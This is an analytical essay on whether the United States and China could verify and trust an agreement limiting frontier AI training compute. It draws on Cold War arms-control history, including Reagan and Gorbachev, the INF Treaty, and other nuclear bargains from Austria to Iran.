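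The treaty's main limit is on the computing used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but would not restrict smaller ones. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, 20 times the proposed limit.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to assemble more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

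The number 16 has some basis. If each chip performed a thousand trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level. But they would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so a small group could secretly do some training that is supposed to need approval.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. They still favor it because they think superintelligence could well cause human extinction, and a government that considers this unlikely will probably not agree.

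Even a government that shared the fears of Scher and colleagues would have reasons to hesitate over their proposed treaty. Better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same amount of computing, so the treaty would also ban some research. Inspectors couldn't verify that ban by counting chips, so they would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. A small team working with pen and paper might be almost impossible to find.

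The treaty would also leave most chips in place to run existing models, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run the same day. Its rival would know and could start one too, but the first government might already be ahead if it had been secretly improving its algorithms. The treaty's last resort against such a project is to disrupt it, which brings back the dangers of sabotage.

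Under Belfield's alternative, an international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear programmes. Only countries that passed could import the best chips. China wants that reward, but Belfield would build the system on existing American export controls, so Chinese officials might see it as the same restrictions run by an international agency.

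### Counting missiles and checking software

Missiles were also once hard to count. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more than better satellites to make the agreements of the 1970s possible. Coe and Vaynman had credited the satellites. Both changes probably helped.

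Analysts could learn much of what they needed to know from a photograph of a missile silo, and it would usually still be accurate a month later. But a photograph can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and they could run a chatbot in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Models are also easier to copy than missiles, because anyone who has a model's weights can put them on a few disks without needing a factory. A new algorithm can also make the amount of computing permitted last year dangerous.

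Developers train frontier AI models on huge clusters of chips, which are the nearest thing in AI to a missile silo. As long as developers need these clusters, inspectors have something large and expensive to look for. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less convincing if developers learned to train such models on scattered chips or with far less computing power.

If Vaynman and Volpe are right about the rockets, changing a technology can help verification as much as improving the cameras used to monitor it. Chipmakers could design chips to record their own work specifically to help arms control, whereas countries put missiles in silos for other reasons.

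### Would building the tools early show good faith?

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, an advocacy post, argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow AI down without naive trust. Paying for research on such tools would be weak evidence of good faith, because it is cheap and a government that planned to cheat would learn where the tools fail. Some of the tools also have other uses. Chips that report their location, for example, would help the United States enforce its export controls, so China would have little reason to treat them as a friendly gesture.

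Letting a rival's engineers install monitoring devices in a big data centre is more convincing because, like opening a facility to visitors, it is riskier for a government that plans to cheat than for a sincere one. The signal would become stronger as the devices covered more of the country's chips, leaving fewer for secret work.

Some American interest in verification openly depends on whether the United States can keep its lead without an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve that lead. A Chinese reader could take this to mean that Americans want an agreement only if they can't win. But the lead is small, and American officials can't count on keeping it. This gives them a selfish reason to want verification, which Chinese officials may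 find easier to believe than goodwill.

Inspection tools can't make governments want to negotiate. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that we should ask why adversaries would want to negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Even so, there is a practical case for developing the tools early, because governments that decide they want an agreement after a serious accident will have only the tools that already exist. American and Chinese engineers could begin by testing power meters together in an ordinary data centre that holds no secrets. A government that planned to cheat might agree to this as readily as a sincere one, but both countries would learn whether the meters worked.

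## How did Reagan and Gorbachev get from denunciation to a treaty?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries later destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Historians can now read once-secret papers from both governments, so we can check what each side gave up with each step it took and which officials in Washington that step persuaded.

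### An insult and a war game

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in his *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the National Association of Evangelicals* (1983), where he tried to persuade clergymen not to support a freeze on nuclear weapons. The insult drew more attention than his call in the same speech to cut the world's nuclear arsenals and one day eliminate them.

Relations got worse that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada. It was also about to station new missiles in Western Europe that could reach Moscow in roughly ten minutes. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. This time they used new message formats and simulated the full progression from normal readiness to general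 alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets "were genuinely worried" and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger, according to records republished by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses Eastern European archives to argue that Soviet leaders never took the exercise for a real attack. An air force commander in Poland could have been alarmed while the leaders in Moscow were not, which would fit much of the evidence on both sides.

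In June 1984 CIA director William Casey argued in a memo, which *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) reproduces, that expensive military moves made the Soviet Union's fear more believable. The Soviet armed forces had deployed submarines, delayed troop rotations and stopped helping with the harvest. Casey distinguished these moves from bluster, which takes little effort, much as the theory of costly signals does. The next day the officials chiefly responsible for the CIA's own estimate suggested that he play this down, because they didn't believe Soviet leaders feared an imminent conflict.

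A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended it. By the following June he was writing that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". This view is close to the spiral model, although his arms build-up followed the deterrence model. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that Reagan had thought the fear was either strange or fake and that he should ignore it, but the diary is probably better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

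### A friendly speech, fourteen months before Gorbachev

On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a speech on Soviet relations that his officials had begun planning on 19 November 1983. He said he wanted "genuine cooperation", and he imagined two Soviet citizens, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and talking about their children. He also accused the Soviet government of violating arms agreements and stealing industrial secrets.

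When Reagan's tone changed, Yuri Andropov still led the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not take office until March 1985, so the change can't have been a reaction to him.

Reagan sacrificed almost nothing by making the speech, and Moscow gave it correspondingly little weight. The White House had sent the Soviet foreign ministry the text in advance, but the official news agency, TASS, dismissed it as propaganda, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. TASS had some grounds for this, since Reagan's diary records that his staff had written the speech to counter Soviet claims that he didn't really want peace. The speech was much more welcome in Western Europe, where the West German foreign minister's aides said he had danced for joy while reading it.

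Reagan had little reason to object to the Soviet reaction, because he had said in the same *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* (1984) that cooperation is "built on deeds, not words".

### A deed that Washington ignored

Gorbachev soon took a concrete step by halting Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and inviting the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing throughout, but he extended the halt several times and did not resume testing until February 1987.

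The Soviet government said it had made "serious sacrifices" of its own security by not testing, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. There is some independent evidence that the halt was politically difficult for Gorbachev. In an August 1986 analysis now in the Reagan Library, an American government analyst judged that Gorbachev was mainly appealing to Reagan's critics in the West. But the analyst also noticed how hard Gorbachev was trying to justify the halt to his own public, and suspected that he was under pressure to resume testing.

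The halt did not win over the administration, although both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of a test ban. Gorbachev could end it whenever he liked, but a bigger problem was that the administration wanted to test for its own reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reports that in August 1986 a State Department spokesman said a halt was not in America's security interests. Officials who held that view would have refused to stop testing even if they had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere.

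One part of the offer did get a response. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. Soviet governments had refused such inspections for decades, and Reagan replied by proposing that experts from both sides discuss verification, according to Time magazine.

### Geneva, an offer of abolition, and Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, at their countries' first summit in more than six years. They agreed that a nuclear war "can not be won and should never be fought", but made little progress on weapons.

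In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed a three-stage timetable for abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive (2016) has published records of the American debate that followed. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda". Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought Gorbachev was trying to kill the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space. Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000. The secretary of state, George Shultz, told his staff that he shared some of Reagan's enthusiasm, although the Nuclear Museum's account quotes the historian Richard Rhodes saying that nobody who mattered in the administration shared it.

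Reagan wrote in his diary that if Gorbachev's plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal it. In April Gorbachev asked visiting congressmen why nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word". Both men wanted the United States to test the offer by accepting part of it, though Gorbachev thought the Americans had dismissed it. Reagan's formal reply took up only the proposal on intermediate-range missiles.

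The Soviet military planners who drafted the plan put the chance of American agreement close to zero and wanted the propaganda value, but Gorbachev took it seriously and so trapped his generals into supporting deep cuts. On the American side, Reagan had proposed the "zero option" in 1981, under which the Soviets would remove about 1,100 missiles and America would not deploy missiles it had yet to build. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that some officials later said the proposal was meant to fail, while others denied it. The 1987 treaty grew out of both proposals, so an offer can apparently lead to an agreement even if some of the people behind it don't intend it to succeed.

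At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories and Reagan refused. Reagan repeatedly promised to share the finished system, but Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously from a country that wouldn't even sell the Soviet Union dairy equipment. Reagan seems to have meant his promise, but he would have left office long before the system was ready to share. This created a commitment problem, which American export controls made worse.

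### What each side gave up in the treaty

For four months after Reykjavik, the Soviet government refused to sign anything on intermediate-range missiles without a deal on SDI. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop the condition, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed the next day. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memo (2019), Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major new initiative could persuade the administration to negotiate seriously in its last two years. He also hoped to distract Europeans from the Soviet nuclear tests that were about to resume.

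More concessions followed in April. Shultz asked for the treaty to cover the Oka, a new and highly mobile Soviet missile. The Soviets said its range was only 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500 km. Gorbachev still agreed to destroy all 239 of them, which Soviet officers resented. American negotiators had also proposed inspections at any time and place, and were surprised when the Soviets accepted.

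Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it lasted until 2019. The two sides destroyed the following missiles.

| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

These totals make the treaty look like stronger evidence of Soviet good faith than it was. Soviet leaders especially feared the American missiles because of their short flight times, so even a Soviet government planning to cheat would have wanted them gone. Former president Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, objected that the treaty would leave Europe facing a much larger Soviet army with fewer nuclear weapons to deter it. The inspections were probably better evidence of good faith, because a government planning to cheat would have had more reason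 to fear them. Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on inspection became a symbol of growing trust.

The inspections also embarrassed the Americans. At the Washington summit, the head of the Soviet armed forces, Marshal Akhromeyev, offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under the next treaty. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." The US Navy refused on-site checks of its cruise missiles. As Coe and Vaynman would expect, a government can refuse inspections without planning to cheat.

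By then Reagan had largely made up his mind. He overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and in Red Square in May 1988 he took back the phrase "evil empire". American public opinion had also shifted, and 65% had a favourable impression of Gorbachev in a poll taken after the summit.

Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, was still skeptical two weeks before the signing. In a memo, he described Gorbachev's reforms as a "breathing space" before the Soviet Union resumed expanding its military power. He predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to arms cuts that protected Soviet advantages and would keep supporting his allies in the Third World, claims that later events could disprove.

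### Afghanistan and the speech at the United Nations

The second prediction proved wrong in less than three months. In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, where they had been fighting since 1979, and the last of them left a year later. This meant abandoning a friendly government to its enemies, and the United States did little to make it easier. In December 1988 Yakovlev complained to Matlock that the Americans had shown no desire to encourage a settlement. Sceptics could still say that the Soviets had left only because they couldn't win.

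At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, and withdraw 50,000 troops and thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe.

Documents published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) show what American intelligence officials expected a few weeks before Gorbachev's speech. In an official estimate, they accepted that Moscow might announce a unilateral cut, but predicted that it would really be a reorganisation to make Soviet units better at fighting NATO. While Gorbachev was speaking, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, Douglas MacEachin, was telling a Senate committee that reports of very large cuts were "totally unfounded". After the news came in, he admitted that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier, "we would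 have been told we were crazy".

Dulles had dismissed a Soviet cut more than twice as large in 1956, so the number of men alone can't explain the impact of Gorbachev's cuts. Pulling tanks out of Eastern Europe made a surprise attack on NATO harder, and the move came after the inspections and the retreat from Afghanistan. The cuts were also dangerous for Gorbachev. He had kept the figures from the full Politburo, and officers' anger over his treatment of the army later contributed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

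Even so, Reagan's first comment was that "we'll have to wait and see", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

### Bush starts again

Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, waited longer. He had lunch with Reagan and Gorbachev after the speech and said he would need a little time to review the issues. He and Gorbachev didn't meet again for a year.

Bush had been Reagan's vice-president for eight years, but his advisers were more suspicious of Gorbachev than Reagan's had been. He made Gates deputy to his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. Scowcroft thought Gorbachev would use an early summit to lull the West, and he later described the speech as having "a largely rhetorical flourish". In April 1989 an intelligence estimate recorded an open split between analysts who thought Soviet policy was a tactical pause and those who thought it was a lasting change.

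Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the delay lost at least a year of possible disarmament. But they have read Politburo papers that Bush did not have, and he could not be sure the Soviets would withdraw their tanks as promised. Even after the cuts, Soviet forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's, according to Making the History of 1989's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. It made sense to watch whether the tanks left, but less sense to hold up the treaty on long-range weapons, which would have had its own inspections. Bush and Gorbachev did not sign it until July 1991.

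That September, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its smaller nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev matched him eight days later. This was very close to what Osgood had recommended in 1962. By then the coup had left Gorbachev with little power, and he left office before the end of the year.

### Why did it happen?

Scholars have offered several explanations, and the order of events is hard on all of them.

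Kydd treats the end of the Cold War as a case of reassurance through costly signals, and Deborah Larson makes a related argument in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997). On this view, Gorbachev's concessions persuaded Americans because a hostile Soviet leader would not have made them. The theory correctly predicts that Reagan's 1984 speech would fail in Moscow and that the 1988 troop cuts would make a far bigger impression. It explains Reagan less well, because he wanted to talk before the Soviets had conceded anything.

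Some of this would be explained if people started with different beliefs about whether Gorbachev was sincere. Suppose a sincere Soviet government was twice as likely as a scheming one to sign the INF Treaty, twice as likely to leave Afghanistan, and six times as likely to make the troop cuts. (These figures are invented.) The table shows how three officials would change their estimates of the chance that he was sincere.

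| Before the treaty | After the treaty | After Afghanistan | After the troop cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 73% | 94% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 73% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 56% |

If cooperation requires two-thirds confidence, as in the earlier example, the most trusting official is ready by early 1988 and the most suspicious is still not ready in 1989. Reagan and Scowcroft could therefore both have reasonably drawn different conclusions from the same events.

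Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in International Security in 2000–01, attributed the shift mainly to Soviet economic decline. The Soviet Union could no longer afford its rivalry with the West. Gorbachev made this point to the Politburo in November 1988, warning that the country was spending over twice as much as the United States on its military needs and that publishing the figures would wreck his new foreign policy. Economic decline is the best explanation for why the Soviets made most of the concessions.

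But the economy had also been in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who had not made cuts like these. MacEachin expected economic pressure to force some reduction in military spending but didn't foresee the size of the cuts. Gorbachev's own convictions must have mattered. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes Gorbachev's moral repugnance at nuclear weapons as so strong that Gorbachev may not have wanted to learn more about them than he had to.

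Soviet decline also made Gorbachev harder to believe. Because Gates knew the Soviet economy was weak, he expected Gorbachev to seek a breathing space. Like Dulles, he could attribute any Soviet cuts to weakness. Weakness reassures a rival only if it looks permanent, because otherwise the weaker side could recover and go back on its word.

Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) emphasises the bond that leaders can form face to face. Reagan did come to trust Gorbachev, while Gates, who relied on written analysis, did not. Gorbachev told the Politburo after the Washington summit that the two leaders had talked seriously and as equals, but his private opinion had often been less warm. In April 1987 he described a meeting with Shultz as "good but empty" and complained that the Americans only wanted concessions. The bond did not pass to the next president. Bush and Gorbachev had talked for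 35 minutes in a limousine in 1987 with only an interpreter, and both remembered the conversation fondly, but Bush still ordered a review.

American pressure, which many Americans credit for the treaty, seems to explain only part of it. The missiles that NATO deployed from 1983 gave the Soviets something to bargain for, and the final terms were close to Reagan's original zero option. But the deployment first led Soviet negotiators to walk out. Yakovlev's memo also counts against this explanation, because he recommended the decisive concession when Reagan was politically weak and might have been unable to negotiate without it.

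Pressure probably did more to shape the treaty's terms than to make the Soviet government want one. The Soviets wanted an agreement because of their country's decline and Gorbachev's own beliefs, and Reagan was willing to listen because he believed they might be frightened. The costly signals mattered most to people who initially trusted the Soviets less than Reagan did.

### The price and the delay

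Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 33 months after taking power. American analysts were still arguing about whether he was sincere four years into his rule, slightly longer than the three years Eisenhower and Dulles took to recognize that things had changed after Stalin's death.

The Soviet Union, the weaker side, made most of the concessions. It destroyed more than two missiles for each American one and gave up its demand for limits on SDI. It also left Afghanistan and cut its army, with almost nothing in return.

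A bargain like this would be hard to repeat over AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks its country is in decline, so neither has Gorbachev's reason to give up more than the other. The delay may be an even bigger obstacle, because thirty-three months from the Washington summit of September 2026 would be June 2029, and by then the AI systems that worry the two governments today will be long out of date.

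## What do other nuclear turnabouts show, including those that failed?

Some rivals have turned to cooperation much faster than Reagan and Gorbachev did. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union went from a friendly speech to a signed treaty in eight weeks. Other governments made agreements that collapsed within a few years. The Soviet government signed a ban on biological weapons just before it greatly expanded its programme to make them.

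| Case | What was on offer | What it cost | Who checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1955 | Soviet troops would leave if Austria became neutral | The Soviet occupation zone, in return for payments and a Western withdrawal | Anyone could see the troops go | Austria is still neutral |
| Test ban, 1963 | No American tests in the atmosphere if others also held off | Very little | Each side's own detectors | The treaty is still in force |
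| Biological weapons, 1972 | A complete ban | The American arsenal, which Nixon had already given up | Nobody | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1985–91 | Access to each other's nuclear plants | Secrecy, and an easy route to a bomb | Inspectors from the other country | The inspections continue |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles of certain ranges | 2,692 missiles | Inspectors until 2001, then each side's intelligence | The US left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
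| North Korea, 1994 | A freeze on making plutonium | Several bombs' worth of plutonium, in return for oil and two power reactors | UN inspectors at the known site | It collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Libya, 2003 | An end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | The programmes, in return for normal relations | American, British and international inspectors | NATO helped rebels overthrow the government in 2011 |
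| Iran, 2015 | Limits on enriching uranium | About 98% of its enriched uranium, in return for sanctions relief | UN inspectors | The US left in 2018 |

### Kennedy's halt to nuclear tests

Kennedy had reason to be wary of the Soviet Union, which had paused nuclear tests in 1958, abruptly resumed them in 1961, and secretly put missiles in Cuba in 1962. In his speech of 10 June 1963, *American University Commencement*, he announced that talks on a test ban would begin in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held off too.

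The promise required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November and was not about to start another. The promise was riskier inside Washington. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*, Kennedy and his speechwriter hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case officials there tried to stop it.

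Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) lists further steps that each side matched, including cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons. The governments consulted informally before announcing these steps, but Russia Matters, a Harvard project, notes that they neither negotiated the details nor verified the results.

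The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy Experiment" and treated it as a real-world test of the idea behind GRIT. In his account, small and mostly symbolic gestures reduced tension enough to make real agreements possible. The process then stalled within months. Etzioni thought this happened because the administration had become nervous about the Western public's rising hopes, West Germany was objecting more and more, and an election was approaching. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article, discusses a firmer approach, in which a country publishes a timetable for cutting its forces and develops inspections if its rivals want them. A timetable might have made it harder for either government to back away from the process.

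Critics doubt that the gestures did much. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to the shock of the Cuban crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need for relief from the cost of the arms race. The timing supports them, since Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The treaty also left both countries free to test underground, and each did so hundreds of times.

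Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing was a bigger sacrifice than Kennedy's gesture, but it failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing. Kennedy's gesture succeeded with a Soviet government that already wanted a test ban. The size of the sacrifice may therefore matter less than whether the other side wants the agreement the gesture is meant to bring about.

The Chinese government called the 1963 test ban treaty a fraud and refused to sign. It was close to building its first bomb, which it exploded the following year, and it saw the treaty as an attempt by two nuclear powers to keep other countries from joining them. Chinese officials can recall this experience when Americans propose limits on frontier AI.

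### What the Soviet Union got for leaving Austria

After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors began saying that peaceful talks could settle any dispute. Eisenhower replied that he wanted deeds, such as a treaty for Austria, which the four victors of the Second World War still occupied. The Soviet Union signed that treaty two years later.

The Austrians were eager for a treaty. In January 1954 their chancellor, Julius Raab, reportedly said he would "swallow everything" to get one, according to *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955* (2010). In April 1955 he and his colleagues struck a bargain in Moscow. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) credits that bargain with sparing Austria the division that Germany suffered. The four powers signed the treaty on 15 May. Ferring's *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War* notes that it promised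 Austrians an end to seventeen years of foreign troops in their country, including the years when those troops were German.

Deborah Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* treats the treaty as a case of Soviet conciliation overcoming American mistrust. The Soviets gave up territory their army held, which a government bent on expansion would be reluctant to do. But they also gained, because Western troops had to leave too and a neutral Austria separated NATO's forces in Germany from those in Italy. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* uses declassified papers to show that the Kremlin held up Austria as an example of what other Western states could gain by becoming neutral. An American who suspected a Soviet plot to break up NATO would have found the treaty consistent with that suspicion.

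The Austrian treaty was a deed that Eisenhower had asked for in 1953, but it did little to change the mind of his secretary of state, Dulles, who attributed it to Soviet weakness and Western firmness. The treaty changed Austria's future and helped bring about a summit in Geneva in July 1955, but the four powers made no progress there on Germany.

### Neighbours who inspected each other

Argentina and Brazil were never as hostile to each other as the superpowers were, but in the early 1980s each had nuclear plants that no outsider could inspect. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* reports that both still kept open the option of building nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes, and that Argentina moved first to end the suspicion.

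The military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* says the agreement led to informal meetings between technical experts. After both countries returned to civilian rule, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney declared in 1985 that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Two years later, Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. Such a plant can make fuel for a power station or, with more work, material for a bomb. Sarney soon returned the invitation.

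In 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Within about a year it carried out its first inspections, using Brazilian inspectors in Argentina and Argentine ones in Brazil. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that such inspectors have a natural motive to look hard, since they would be the most likely victims of the other country's bomb. But neither country then intended to accept the stricter inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the same article. To protect commercial secrets, Brazil also stopped IAEA inspectors in 2004 from getting a full view of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

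By 2018 nobody was seriously worried that Brazil or Argentina would build a bomb, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018). ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, hosts the paper on its website, so this isn't an independent verdict, but few outside experts would dispute it.

Researchers disagree about why the turnabout worked. Another article in Nuclear Engineering International lists the return of democracy, economic reform, confidence-building and the psychology of the leaders as competing explanations. It favors an explanation that starts in the late 1960s, when the two rivals found that they both disliked the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. That account makes the turnabout look less sudden and harder to copy, because the two governments already shared a grievance and scientists had been meeting for years before any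 president opened a plant.

### Secret programmes behind public agreements

In 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and the United States then destroyed its stocks, a large sacrifice that no treaty yet required. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then built a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

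In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian government admitted to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They could not see that the American laboratories were empty, so the Americans did nothing to reassure them by actually giving up their weapons. Doing so may even have encouraged the Soviet programme, since the weapons would give the Soviets a greater advantage if the Americans had none.

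The programme continued while Gorbachev was accepting missile inspections, leaving Afghanistan and cutting his army, which complicates the story of his turnabout with Reagan. Historians dispute how much he knew about the programme and when. Americans were right to conclude from his concessions that he wanted to end the Cold War, but they would have been mistaken to assume that his government was keeping its other promises. A Chinese or American government could likewise be honest about military uses of AI while hiding a training run.

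North Korea's case is more mixed. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised yearly fuel oil, two power reactors by about 2003 and better relations. Inspectors lived near the site and confirmed the freeze, which lasted eight years and probably kept the country from building dozens of bombs.

North Korea meanwhile began work elsewhere on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans were also slow to deliver. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials confronted North Korea about the uranium. The Americans stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its own reactor. It tested a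 bomb in 2006.

Supporters of the deal are right that it worked for plutonium, because inspectors did their job at the site they could visit. Critics are also right that North Korea cheated by working on uranium where inspectors could not go.

### Disarming, and then losing the bargain

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes rather than just freeze them. American aircraft soon flew out tonnes of centrifuge parts and documents. This was very convincing evidence that he was abandoning his nuclear programme, since he could not easily get the equipment back. But he hid some of his chemical weapons stocks, which Libya's new government declared after his fall.

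After Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons program, Western governments lifted sanctions and restored relations. In 2011, Libyans rebelled, Gaddafi threatened Benghazi, and NATO bombed his forces. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion.

This is unfair to the people who negotiated in 2003, who had no such plan and had mostly left office by the time NATO intervened. But that unfairness hardly matters to a government deciding whether to disarm. Libya is one of the clearest historical examples of Patell and Guest's type-shift problem, which is that intentions can change after a promise. Gaddafi was years from having a bomb, and nobody can know whether one would have kept NATO away.

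The Iran deal of 2015 collapsed even though its inspections were working. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and let inspectors monitor its nuclear sites. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the main limits. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, objecting that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

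Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits, which it could do fairly quickly because it had stored its centrifuges instead of destroying them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Before the deal was made, Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that a later president could cancel it because it was not a treaty. Iran agreed to the deal despite that warning, and other governments have seen the result.

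A treaty might not have been much safer. The Senate approved the INF Treaty, which lasted 31 years. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, but American allies eventually agreed with the United States. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. He also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

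Trump therefore ended two of the eight agreements. He had a much better case for leaving the treaty with Russia, which was breaking it, than for leaving the Iran deal. Chinese officials know both stories well, and China was a party to the Iran deal, so they have reason to ask what would keep the next president, or this one, in an agreement on AI.

### How often do rivals make peace?

These eight cases can't provide a success rate, because they were chosen for being famous. In a hypothetical example, governments make 100 serious offers to rivals, and 10 lead to lasting agreements. Historians write about eight of the successes and 12 of the failures, so their readers would think that 40% of offers succeed, rather than 10%. Choosing famous cases can also make success look rarer than it is, because an agreement that nobody breaks soon stops making news. Larson observed that scholars had written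 a great deal about how the superpowers managed crises and little about how they avoided them.

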